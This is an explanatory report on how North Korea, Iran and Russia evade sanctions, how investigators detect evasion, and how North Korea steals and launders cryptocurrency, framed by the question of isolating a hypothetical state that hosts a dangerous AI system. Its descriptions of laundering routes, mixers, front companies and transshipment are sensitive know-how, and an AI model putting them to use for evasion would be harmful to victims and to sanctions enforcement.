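# Sanctions evasion by North Korea, Iran and Russia, and what it shows about isolating an outlaw AI host

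## The sanctions, and the question about an AI host

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, payments, property or travel that one or more governments impose to change how a state, firm or person behaves. North Korea, Iran and Russia are under some of the heaviest sanctions in force. All three still sell abroad, collect foreign money and buy goods that other governments have banned anyone from selling them, including fuel, microchips and machine tools.

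No state has yet sheltered an AI system that most other governments thought dangerous and wanted shut down. If one did, those governments would probably use the measures short of war that they already use, cutting off money, chips and spare parts, and wait. The nearest thing to evidence on whether that would work is how much the three sanctioned states still obtain and what it costs them.

### Whom sanctions bind

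Under primary sanctions, the simplest kind, a government forbids its own citizens, firms and banks to deal with a target and freezes any property the target holds within its jurisdiction. In the United States, the Treasury administers most of these sanctions. It keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals and blocks their US property, and Americans generally may not do business with them, according to *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress.

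Primary sanctions apply only within the jurisdiction of the country that imposes them. A trading house in Dubai breaks no American law when it sells to an Iranian buyer, provided the deal involves no American person, goods or dollars. Governments aim secondary sanctions at firms like this one. According to *Overview of US sanctions laws and regulations*, a guide by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, US officials contend that these sanctions need no link to the United States because they threaten the foreign firm's access to US markets.

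Banks show the mechanism most clearly. A foreign bank usually sends and receives dollars through a correspondent account, which is an account it holds at a US bank. Washington cannot order the foreign bank to drop a customer, but it can order the US bank to close the account, and a bank that cannot clear dollars loses much of its international business. The foreign bank therefore complies out of fear, although the law binds only the US bank. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, dates the active use of this tool to 2010, when Congress restricted new correspondent accounts for foreign banks with forbidden Iranian business. In December 2023 the US government made a similar threat to foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's war industry, as Clyde & Co's *The U.S. Expands Secondary Sanctions Regime to Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) describes.

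The threat of losing American business deters only companies that have some. A large bank earns far more in New York than it could in Tehran, but a company registered last month to buy a single shipment has no American business to lose. US allies sometimes resist too. The EU and Britain have "blocking" rules meant to protect their firms from certain foreign sanctions, and these rules cover the main US statute on Iranian energy, as the trade publication ComplexDiscovery noted in *Senate passes Graham sanctions act, shifting Russia pressure from policy to statute*.

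Export controls require an exporter to get a licence before shipping listed equipment, software or technology to certain countries or users, and the licensing office will usually refuse if the country is heavily sanctioned. Some US controls also cover goods made abroad with American technology, such as chips from a factory in Taiwan. Much of what the controls cover is dual-use, a term that *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a study for the London defence think tank RUSI, applies to items, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. Examples include microchips, bearings and computer-controlled lathes. These goods are hard to police because the lawful trade in them is enormous and a forbidden order looks much like any other.

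Evaders exploit that resemblance mainly through front companies and transshipment. A front company buys, ships or pays in its own name, so the seller never learns who the real user is. Transshipment sends goods through a third country, which hides their final destination or puts them beyond the exporter's control. Arnold adds payments routed through third countries, concealed ownership and virtual currencies, and notes that ordinary money launderers and tax evaders use the same methods.

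### North Korea: binding rules without UN monitors

The UN Security Council first sanctioned North Korea in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and every UN member must apply the sanctions. They have since expanded. Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024) lists an arms embargo, an asset freeze, bans on North Korean exports of coal, minerals, seafood and textiles, and bans on selling the country new ships, helicopters and luxury goods. The UN also restricts fuel imports, with a yearly cap on refined products, as well as specialised training and scientific cooperation. In 2017 the Council gave all states until 2019 to send home North Koreans earning money on their territory. The United States, Japan, Australia and the EU add sanctions of their own.

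These sanctions all remain in force, but the UN has lost its means of finding out who is breaking them. From 2009, a Panel of Experts analysed reports of violations and proposed names for the sanctions list, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The UN secretary-general appointed its eight members, who included a Russian and a Chinese expert. The Security Council renewed the Panel's mandate unanimously for 14 years, but Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The mandate expired on 30 April.

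Russia and the United States explained the veto differently, according to the United Nations' meeting record, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Russia's representative said the sanctions were "detached from reality", had failed to achieve their aims and burdened ordinary North Koreans. He also accused the Panel of recycling biased Western material. Russia had wanted the whole sanctions regime to expire after a year unless the Council renewed it. The American representative said Russia cast the veto because the Panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations over the previous year. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. The timing favours the American account, since several Council members accused Russia at that meeting of obtaining North Korean munitions and missiles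 for its war in Ukraine, a trade that the sanctions forbid.

The Council's sanctions committee still exists, and states remain legally bound by the sanctions. Japan, South Korea and the United States announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on 16 October 2024 to fill the gap in monitoring. The other eight members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The team's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia*, appeared in May 2025. A second, on hackers and IT workers, followed later that year, and a third, on labourers abroad, in September 2026.



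38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) argues that the MSMT is both freer and weaker than the Panel. Russia and China could keep awkward findings about their own firms out of UN reports, but they can't do this with the MSMT's reports. However, the Panel's findings were harder to dismiss as Western politics when Russian and Chinese experts had also signed them. MSMT members that trade heavily with China may soften what they publish, and neutral governments may not answer the team's questions. 38 North expects multinational companies to read the reports most closely, because they fear losing access to Western finance. If so, the team's influence depends largely on national sanctions, especially American ones.

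This is roughly the situation in December 2026. In late October, the 11 states and the EU reaffirmed their monitoring and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber operations and overseas workers. Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reported that North Korea's foreign ministry called the measures "futile".

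### Iran: UN sanctions whose existence is in dispute

American sanctions on Iran are decades old and do not depend on the UN. One of the main laws behind them, the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996, restricts funding for the country's energy and weapons sectors. It was due to expire at the end of 2026, but a law President Trump signed in September extends it through 2031.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, with a "snapback" procedure for restoring them that no permanent member could veto. France, Germany and Britain started that procedure in late August 2025, accusing Iran of exceeding the limits on enriched uranium and obstructing inspectors. The sanctions returned the following month.

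Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. The Russian delegation maintains that Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, expired on 18 October 2025 and that this took the matter off the Council's agenda (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The snapback should also have revived an expert panel for Iran. The panel never had any members, because the Council must agree on appointments by consensus, and on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the extension of its mandate. Eleven members voted for the extension, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported that by October the United States was seeking a new monitoring body.

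In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed Iran as a target of UN sanctions. Two permanent members of the Security Council, including China, do not consider it one. Chinese firms matter a great deal to Iranian trade, and a Chinese firm considering an Iranian contract has more reason to worry about the US Treasury than about the UN.

### Russia: a coalition without a UN mandate

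Russia can veto any Security Council measure against itself, so the UN has imposed none. The sanctions that followed the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 come from a coalition that includes the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan. China, India, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates have no legal duty to join. Coalition members coordinate their export controls, notably through the Common High Priority list, which has 50 customs codes for the goods they consider most critical to Russian weapons.

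The EU adopted its 21st package of sanctions against Russia on 23 July 2026. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) describes 218 new listings, the most since the war began, and transaction bans that now cover more than 100 Russian banks. It also reports that 673 vessels are under sanctions as part of the "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry Russian oil outside Western controls. The package tightened export restrictions on 51 organisations that supply Russia's war industry or help it to get round sanctions. Twenty-seven of them are outside Russia, including 14 in China and Hong Kong.

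The Commission credits sanctions with making Russian procurement "harder, more expensive, and of lower quality". But it is judging its own policy, and the trade figures given with the claim are not enough to show whether it is true. EU exports to Russia were 66% lower in 2025 than in 2021, but that figure excludes European goods that reached Russia through intermediaries. The 27 foreign listings suggest that the EU takes this indirect trade seriously.

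President Trump signed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act on 18 September 2026. It provides for sanctions on Russian officials, banks and energy tankers, and lets the president put tariffs of up to 100% on goods from the five largest importers of Russian oil or gas, according to Xinhua's *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill into law* (2026). The five leading facilitators of Russian sanctions evasion could face the same tariffs, notes FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group. Such tariffs apply the idea of secondary sanctions to whole economies instead of single firms. Their effect depends on the president's willingness to use them, because the text that the Senate passed in August allowed him to waive any sanction or duty in the national interest, ComplexDiscovery reported. Three House Democrats objected that the act expanded his tariff powers "while failing to mandate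 sanctions on Russia". The White House issued an executive order, *Implementing the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026* (2026), in mid-October.

### What an outlaw AI host would need

An outlaw AI host is a state or territory that runs an AI system most other governments want shut down, or that lets someone else, such as a company, run one there. As of December 2026, no state fits this definition. No treaty sets out what other governments should do if one did, although researchers have proposed international agreements for this purpose.

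Such a host would have six main needs, and the three sanctioned states have had to meet some of them already.

| Need | What it includes | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's H100, built to train and run large AI models | Microchips for Russian and Iranian weapons; smuggled accelerators |
| Power and cooling | Electricity, transformers, backup generators, chillers | North Korean fuel imports; little for cooling |
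| Spare parts | Replacements for failed chips, network equipment and pumps | Foreign machine tools and their parts in Russia and Iran |
| Money | Currency that foreign sellers will accept | Oil sales, stolen cryptocurrency, wages from abroad |
| Network access | Links to users, data and computers elsewhere | North Korean hackers and remote workers |
| Skilled people | Engineers who can build and run the system | Few; North Korea mostly sends workers out |

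The sanctions cases match an AI host's situation most closely on money, since foreign sellers want payment whatever they are selling. The match is looser for accelerators. A missile uses a modest number of chips, many of them old and cheap, while a large AI data centre uses tens of thousands of recent ones that have to work together. A country that can smuggle enough parts for its missiles may still fall far short of what a data centre needs.

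The comparison is weakest for network access and skilled people. The UN's sanctions on North Korea include no general ban on internet connections, so they are little guide to what would happen to a host if other governments tried to cut its links. The sanctions do restrict specialised training, which sets some precedent for keeping expertise out. But a host that lacked engineers would have to attract them or train them at home, and North Korea's labour exports are no evidence of how easily it could do either.

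A single smuggled chip shows that smuggling is possible, but judging whether isolation works requires knowing how much arrives, at what price, how late and in what condition, and how likely outsiders are to notice.

Volume comes first because it limits the size of whatever the buyer is building. It is often uncertain, even when the trade is hard to hide. The *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), reprinted by Mr. Sanctions, gives the MSMT's estimate of North Korean labourers abroad as 35,600 to 101,280. Price is best expressed as a premium over what other buyers pay, so that 0% means the same price and 300% means four times as much. A rich host could afford a premium that would ruin a poor one. Delay is the extra time it takes to get a thing, and it would hurt an AI host more than most buyers, because a chip that arrives two years late is two years behind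 its rivals. Quality covers fakes, worn-out goods, older models, and equipment that comes without the maker's software updates or repairs.

The chance of being noticed matters because other governments can act only on what they detect, and a host that built up its stock unseen might finish before they agreed on a response. It is also the hardest of the five to estimate, because undetected shipments aren't counted.

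## How investigators expose sanctions evasion, and what they miss

Investigators outside government track sanctions evaders mainly through the radio signals their ships emit, the customs records of their goods, the factory markings on their microchips and the public ledgers that record most of their cryptocurrency transfers. Each method has its own typical errors, and some kinds of trade escape all of them.

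### Following a ship

Large merchant ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transmitter that broadcasts the ship's identity and position. A ship generally has two identification numbers. Its International Maritime Organization (IMO) number stays with the hull for life, while its Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI) comes from the flag state and can change when the ship changes owners. An investigator plots the broadcast positions and compares them with satellite images of the same waters taken at the same time. If the ship is not where its signal places it, someone is faking the signal.

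Justin Hastings, Keramat Hasani and Puay Guan Goh, researchers in Sydney and Singapore, followed one tanker this way in The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship*. A Japanese yard built the ship in 1991, and South Korean firms ran it on ordinary routes. By June 2019 it was called New Konk, and a photograph shows it transferring oil at sea to another vessel, the Vifine. The companies that owned the two ships had the same address in Hong Kong. That October, New Konk stopped broadcasting its own identification numbers. In 2020 it used the MMSI, or radio identification number, of the Mouson 328, another ship in North Korea's fleet, which had taken a new number. The UN Panel of Experts detected the switch because a satellite image showed a ship of New Konk's size and shape. A shipyard in eastern China later repainted New Konk's red deck green, and the ship left under a new name,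 F.Lonline.

In April 2023 the tanker New Konk's signal vanished in the East China Sea and came back ten days later off southern China. Satellite images show that the ship had never left Sansha Bay, on China's east coast. It then sailed north through the Yellow Sea, and a satellite image from 3 July shows it transferring oil to the Chang Hae 2, which took the cargo to a terminal at Nampo in North Korea. Meanwhile, New Konk's false track had passed through the Taiwan Strait and jumped to the South China Sea and back. The ship broke down later that year and the researchers lost track of it. A signal with its IMO number appeared in June 2025, probably from a different ship.

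Investigators' weakest step is judging whether two images show the same ship, because similar ships are easy to confuse. A missing transmitter signal is weak evidence of evasion by itself, because receivers also lose signals in crowded waters. The work is also slow, and the three researchers estimate that North Korea's shadow fleet has up to 750 vessels.

Counting ships is quicker than identifying them. *Quantifying Increases in Maritime Activity in Information-Denied Environments Using Open-Source SAR Data* (Johnson, 2025) uses 494 free radar images of the river at Nampo, taken between 2015 and 2025. Radar works through cloud, and a steel hull returns a strong echo. Johnson's script marked the bright pixels, joined neighbouring ones into clusters and discarded clusters too small or too big to be a large ship. On 52 images that Johnson also counted by hand, the script was off by 0.81 ships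 on average. By its count, traffic had at least tripled from its 2015–2019 level. But the script misses small boats, skips January and February because river ice produces false echoes, and can't distinguish a smuggler from a lawful ship.

### Company registries and customs records

Company registries list each firm's directors, address and founding date. Investigators search them for details that supposedly unrelated firms share, such as the Hong Kong address behind New Konk and the Vifine. C4ADS's *Dispatched* (2022) combined registry documents with tax filings and trade records to map the companies behind North Korea's labour exports. *Ships Exporting DPRK Coal Owned by UK Companies*, by the corporate data seller Sayari, traced ships linked to sanctioned coal traders to British-registered owners. A shared address can mislead, though, because one company-formation agent may provide the same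 address to thousands of unconnected clients.

Customs records can show a buyer changing suppliers. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), written with the British investigators Conflict Armament Research (CAR), traces purchases by KB Navis, which makes a navigation unit found in Russian missiles. KB Navis stopped buying from Europe right after February 2022, while its trade with one company in China grew.

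Investigators can also use customs data to expose diversion without identifying any firm, by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. This method is called mirror statistics. Country A publishes what it exported to B, B publishes what it imported from A, and the two figures should roughly agree. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, A's trucks reach B by driving through C, and A has just imposed sanctions on C.

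| Ball bearings (invented numbers) | Year before sanctions | Year after sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| A's recorded exports to B | $100m | $200m |
| B's recorded imports from A | $105m | $126m |
| Imports divided by exports | 1.05 | 0.63 |

B's figure is normally 5% higher, because import values include freight and insurance and export values don't. B should therefore have recorded about $210m after the sanctions, but $84m of that is missing. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. If $21m of bearings were still in transit on 31 December, B will record them the following year, and B's customs officers may have filed others under a different product code. That leaves up to $63m of bearings that may have stayed in C.

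Because innocent gaps are so common, the useful signal is a sudden change in the ratio. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) found that the ratio for European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan was stable from 2017 to 2021, then fell sharply in 2022, with more than $2 billion of goods a year going missing. Customs officers usually watch imports more closely than exports because they collect tax on imports, so a shortfall on the import side is harder to explain innocently.

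The method works only if both countries report their trade accurately and in detail. Chupilkin and his colleagues had to leave out Austria, France and Malta because their data had gaps, and Tajikistan and Turkmenistan publish no detailed import figures. Mirror statistics also miss goods that B actually imports and then resells to C, because A's and B's records agree. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, looked for such resale by comparing countries' purchases of each product from the EU with their sales of it to Russia, and found only limited evidence of it.

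### Taking weapons apart

When a missile or drone comes down in Ukraine, investigators can photograph its circuit boards and read the markings on each part. A brand mark points to a manufacturer, and a date code gives the week or month of production. If the part has a serial or batch number, the manufacturer can use it to look up the part's first buyer. CAR has documented well over 12,000 parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons since February 2022 and sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace them, according to Hayes.

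The newest date code among a missile's parts shows the earliest date anyone could have assembled it. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) describes more than 290 foreign parts from a missile that hit Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. Half had readable date codes, from which CAR concluded that North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023. Buying the parts, building the missile, shipping it to Russia and firing it therefore took less than ten months from that date.

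Tracing parts takes investigators further back in the supply chain but rarely identifies the smuggler. CAR found parts from one EU manufacturer in three North Korean missiles, and the manufacturer confirmed that it had lawfully sold them to a distributor in Hong Kong. The distributor's reported customers were three Chinese wholesalers, one of which had attended trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009. Investigators can still only infer how the parts got from the wholesalers to the missile factory.

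The markings can also mislead. An American brand name doesn't mean an American factory made the chip, and CAR has confirmed with manufacturers that some parts are counterfeit. Many cheap parts have no serial number. A 2019 chip in a Russian missile may have come from a stockpile, in which case it isn't evidence of evasion. Investigators see only some of the wreckage, and it is often badly burnt.

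Physical evidence is a useful check on rumour. In 2022 the US commerce secretary said that Russian forces were stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for missile parts. Re:Russia, an analysis website, made a similar claim in its 2023 summary of a Kyiv School of Economics study. Conflict Armament Research's inspections have found no direct evidence of this.

The largest public collection of such finds is Ukraine's War and Sanctions database. The country's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, launched it with more than 2,000 parts, and military intelligence now runs it. The NACP says that soldiers recover the weapons and that a state forensic institute and other research centres identify the parts. Users can search by manufacturer or by the country of its headquarters. Some entries include 3D models that DroneXL (2026) found detailed enough to read the maker's name on each chip. Some makers remain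 unidentified, including those of two parts in one navigation antenna, according to dev.ua.

On 13 November 2026, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons* listed 6,377 components from 214 weapons, up from 5,534 from 190 weapons in March. The average stayed close to 30 components per weapon, so the list grew because investigators examined more weapons, and its growth is not evidence that Russia is importing more chips.

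### Tracing cryptocurrency

Bitcoin's public ledger shows payments between addresses but doesn't name their owners. Tracing firms begin by grouping addresses that seem to have the same owner. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) explains how Chainalysis's Reactor program does this. If several addresses jointly fund one payment, the program treats them as having a single owner, because people very rarely share the private keys that control their coins. It also looks for transaction patterns specific to one service, and its operators add outside information such as leaked data and court documents. When the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, police can demand the customer's name.

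Nobody has compiled an error rate for Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software. A Chainalysis witness could not give one at a 2023 hearing, according to CoinDesk's *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023). The court admitted the evidence anyway, partly because a cooperating defendant had checked a set of grouped addresses and found 99.9146% of them correct. The witness also testified that the software tends to miss addresses rather than add wrong ones. Outside researchers can't easily test such claims because they lack payments with known owners to check against and tracing firms rarely share their data, according to *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021).

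The trail is harder to follow on Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs. *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (Xing, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes where investigators can lose it. Swapping one token for another can trigger a complicated series of transfers between programs. A "bridge" takes in coins on one blockchain and pays out on another, so investigators have to find the matching payment there. *Bridging the Opacity* (2026) matched Ethereum transfers to Bitcoin payments for some of the money stolen from the exchange Bybit in 2025. A "mixer" pools many users' deposits and pays them out to new addresses, leaving no visible link between deposit and payout.

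Xing and his colleagues built software that found 98.6% of the known laundering addresses in ten past cases, though that figure excludes any addresses earlier investigators missed. The software was much less effective against mixers. The thieves used a mixer called Tornado Cash in 18 of 20 cases, and the software could suggest likely withdrawals in only seven. In one of those seven, a theft from the exchange KuCoin, public reports supported 222 of the software's 442 suggestions.

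### Known cases are a biased sample

Suppose investigators confirm 30 smuggled shipments in a year. The true total is 60 if they catch half of all shipments, and 300 if they catch a tenth. Confirmed cases therefore give only a minimum, and estimating the total requires a detection rate that nobody knows.

Later corrections give some idea of how far published totals can fall below the true amount. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate of illicit cryptocurrency receipts for 2023 to $46.1 billion, from $24.2 billion a year earlier. Its rival TRM Labs raised its own 2023 estimate from $34.8 billion to over $58 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) found 39 times more revenue for one ransomware gang after a fuller search for the gang's payment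 addresses. The same study warns that some counting methods greatly overestimate revenue, so a published total isn't necessarily a minimum.

North Korean coal presents a similar problem. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that South Korea's spy agency estimates exports of 1.5 million tons in 2025, which the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights calls a "bare minimum". That much coal would fill fewer than 40 bulk carriers. The group's count of large ships in satellite images of five ports rose from 783 in 2019 to 3,756 in 2025. It includes ships with any cargo, and the same ship can appear in several images, so the count can't be converted into tons of coal.

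Known cases also over-represent careless evaders. A ship's crew that broadcasts a false track across dry land gets caught sooner than one that fakes a plausible voyage, and a buyer who uses the same firm for years leaves more records than one who uses it once. Studying only the evaders who were caught therefore makes evasion look clumsier and easier to stop than it is.

Trends in detected evasion can mislead for a related reason. Sanctioned North Korean ships made 25 foreign port calls in 2025, up from four in 2019, and suspected ship-to-ship transfers reached an 11-year high of 91, according to Lloyd's List's *North Korea's sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark*. The researchers who produced the figures blame the loss of UN monitoring. Some of the rise is probably real, but some may have come from crews that stopped hiding because they had less to fear.

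Outsiders can track large ships at known ports, European exports to Russia's neighbours and big thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges fairly well. They know which types of foreign chip Russian missiles contain, but not how many Russia buys. They see much less when both governments in a trade keep quiet. More than two years ago, Russia stopped telling the UN sanctions committee about its oil deliveries to North Korea, a South Korean lawmaker said in UNITED24 Media's *North Korea Exceeds UN Oil Import Cap by Seven Times*. Small boats, hand-carried chips, cash and debts that traders offset among themselves are almost invisible.

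AI accelerators would be hard to detect once they were inside a guarded data centre. Investigators can examine the chips in a missile after it lands, but the accelerators would stay in the building. Outsiders would have to catch them in transit or infer their presence from the building and its power supply.

### What happens after exposure

Evaders adapt quickly, partly because new companies are cheap. Hayes notes that a Hong Kong company needs no physical office there and that its real owner can live elsewhere. A network can use such a company for a single order and abandon it before investigators trace the goods. Evaders can also use published evidence to learn what to hide. CAR withholds unique markings from its photographs, and in its report on the Kharkiv missile it did not name the manufacturers it was about to contact.

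Exposure sometimes leads to action. The United States seized the North Korean cargo ship Wise Honest in May 2019, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). After the UN Panel told governments when North Korean ships were flying their flags, the number of flags in use appeared to fall markedly, according to FDD (2020), a Washington think tank. Ukraine has given partner governments hundreds of serial numbers from recovered parts. One Dutch company's components then disappeared from Shahed drones, a Ukrainian official said in the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026). He added that parts made in 2025 were still reaching Russia from the United States, Germany, Japan and elsewhere.

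Exposure often leads to little action. When RUSI and the news service NK Pro identified 17 North Korean ships moving coal between vessels at sea, only four were under sanctions, according to Sayari's *Hong Kong-Based Shipping Company Tied to North Korea-Flagged Coal Smuggling Vessel*. China can block UN sanctions on its own companies. National sanctions don't always stop the trade either. CAR found oscillators made by JSC Morion in several types of Russian missile. The United States then sanctioned the company in October 2024, and the EU followed in February 2025. In September 2025 Hayes reported that Morion was still importing components through an intermediary in China that the United States had sanctioned but the EU had not.

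## How North Korea steals and launders cryptocurrency

North Korea turned to stealing cryptocurrency around 2017, as its economy weakened and UN sanctions tightened. The industry was growing fast and its security was immature, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). Stealing coins requires only a way into a victim's computers, while selling coal abroad requires ships and a customer willing to break the sanctions. After a theft, North Korea must still find someone who will turn the coins into money it can spend.

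The two largest thefts attributed to North Korea hit cryptocurrency exchanges, companies that trade coins and often store them for their customers. Hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, in February 2025 and about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, in October 2026. North Korea denies the Binance theft.

### From first contact to theft

The hackers usually start by posing as recruiters, investors or executives. They contact someone in the cryptocurrency industry by email or on LinkedIn, and build trust before sending a file or meeting link that infects the target's computer. In 2024, for example, a fake recruiter sent a supposed pre-interview test to an employee of Ginco, a company that stored coins for the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. A few months later the hackers used their access to alter DMM Bitcoin's transfer requests and stole $308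 million. In December the exchange announced that it would close.

Suppliers like Ginco are attractive targets because they store the secret keys that control an exchange's coins, or provide the software its staff use to approve transfers. A hacker inside the supplier can get past transfer limits and other safeguards, and may also reach several exchanges at once. The hackers reached Bybit through a supplier called Safe{Wallet}.

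Requiring several people to approve a transfer doesn't always prevent theft. WazirX, an Indian exchange that lost about $235 million in July 2024, needed four digital signatures, three from its own staff and one from its supplier. Investigators found no evidence that hackers had broken into the three staff devices. Security researchers suspect that the staff thought they were approving an ordinary transfer but were signing a change to the program that controlled the wallet.

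The hackers who attacked Binance targeted its employees. According to the company's account, summarised in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026; the figure is in Singapore dollars), a developer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a software tool in June that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but by then the hackers knew who worked on the wallet team. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company, including a video meeting with its "CEO", and downloaded malicious code.

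On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. On 29 October they began moving coins out, taking 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in the first four minutes. Binance detected the large transfers and suspended withdrawals, but the hackers could continue because they had given themselves authorisations that Binance had no ready procedure for revoking. The last transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

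Three tracing firms attributed the theft to North Korea within about a day, and the FBI did the same on 31 October, as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The FBI calls the hackers TraderTraitor, the name it also uses for those who robbed Bybit. Part of the tracing firms' case is based on the thieves' habits, such as how they fund their wallets and test them with small payments, which other criminals could copy. One firm, Elliptic, also linked a wallet that received Binance's coins to an earlier theft from the exchange Bitget. That is stronger evidence, although the same link could appear if two different thieves used one launderer.

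### Turning stolen coins into money

The thieves have to move quickly at first because some companies can cancel the coins they issue. Tether and Circle issue USDT and USDC, which are stablecoins, or tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Both companies can block an address, destroy the tokens in it and issue new ones to the victim. No company issues ether, the main coin of the Ethereum blockchain, so no company can cancel it. The FBI observed that the hackers converted most of their Binance loot into ether, probably for this reason.

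They also scatter the coins. According to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains in the first few days. Funds reached a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder thinks software did this under human supervision, without an AI agent. At that speed, a list of suspect wallets goes out of date within hours, so an exchange can clear a wallet that receives stolen coins later the same day.

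Next, the launderers swap the stolen coins for other cryptocurrencies and mix them with other people's coins. By late November, more than $600 million of the Binance loot had gone through THORChain, an online exchange that does not check its users' identities, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). Another $342 million had gone through a "coinjoin" service, a mixer that combines many users' coins in a single transaction. The THORChain estimate may count some money twice, and the two sums may overlap, since a launderer can swap coins and then mix them.

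The FBI asked the industry, including THORChain's operators, to block the thieves' addresses. Several services replied that they are decentralised and can't stop anyone from trading. Chad Barraford, a co-founder of THORChain, argued that criminals would go elsewhere if it shut down.

A theft from the crypto project Munchables gives some reason to doubt that argument. The thieves, North Korean IT workers with inside access, needed to move their loot off a small blockchain called Blast. The outside services that could do this quickly handled only 3 ether at a time, and Blast's own route had a 14-day wait. The money went back to Munchables, and Chainalysis thinks this was probably partly because the thieves failed to launder it. They were inexperienced launderers, and TraderTraitor would have planned better. But the case suggests that large thefts depend on services with enough capacity to move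 the loot quickly, and there may be few of them.

North Korea eventually has to convert most of the coins into ordinary money, usually through an over-the-counter broker. A broker buys coins directly from the seller and pays in cash or by bank transfer, so the seller does not need an account at an exchange that checks identities. The MSMT found that North Korea relies heavily on such brokers in China and has used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from thefts and from its IT workers abroad. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) lists other routes, including exchanges with few identity checks, criminal escrow services, and "money mules", people who can pass a bank's checks and move the money for someone else.

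The whole process took about seven months for the Bybit funds. The MSMT, citing information from its member governments, reports that the thieves had converted all of them into ordinary currency by September 2025. The Binance theft was larger, and the laundering is at an earlier stage. Ari Redbord of the tracing firm TRM Labs expects it to take months or even years.

North Korea may not have to wait that long to be paid. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands the stolen funds almost immediately to Chinese criminal groups for a lump sum or a percentage. If so, the people now moving Binance's coins are mostly Chinese launderers, and a freeze in December would hurt them without affecting North Korea's payment.

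Even then, freezes could cost North Korea money by lowering what launderers will pay. In a hypothetical example, launderers who expect to lose a fifth of the coins to freezes and want a tenth of the face value as profit would pay at most 70 cents for each stolen dollar. If they expected to lose two fifths, they would pay at most 50 cents. The launderers who bought the Binance coins have a good reason to ask for a bigger discount next time.

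### How much of the loot is worth anything

Binance says that about $2.85 billion of the stolen coins, 45% of the total, are frozen. Tether and Circle froze most of this by acting quickly. The day after the theft, White estimated that $2.4 billion of the frozen money was in their stablecoins and would almost certainly go back to Binance. Other services had blocked roughly $600 million more, but many of them cannot return it. Coins that cannot be returned may stay permanently in wallets that only the thieves control and nobody can empty, in which case Binance would lose more than North Korea gains.

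That leaves about $3.45 billion. On 22 November, $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Very roughly $1.1 billion had therefore left those wallets in the first three and a half weeks. Some of that may have reached brokers, but public ledgers don't record how much cash anyone received for it.

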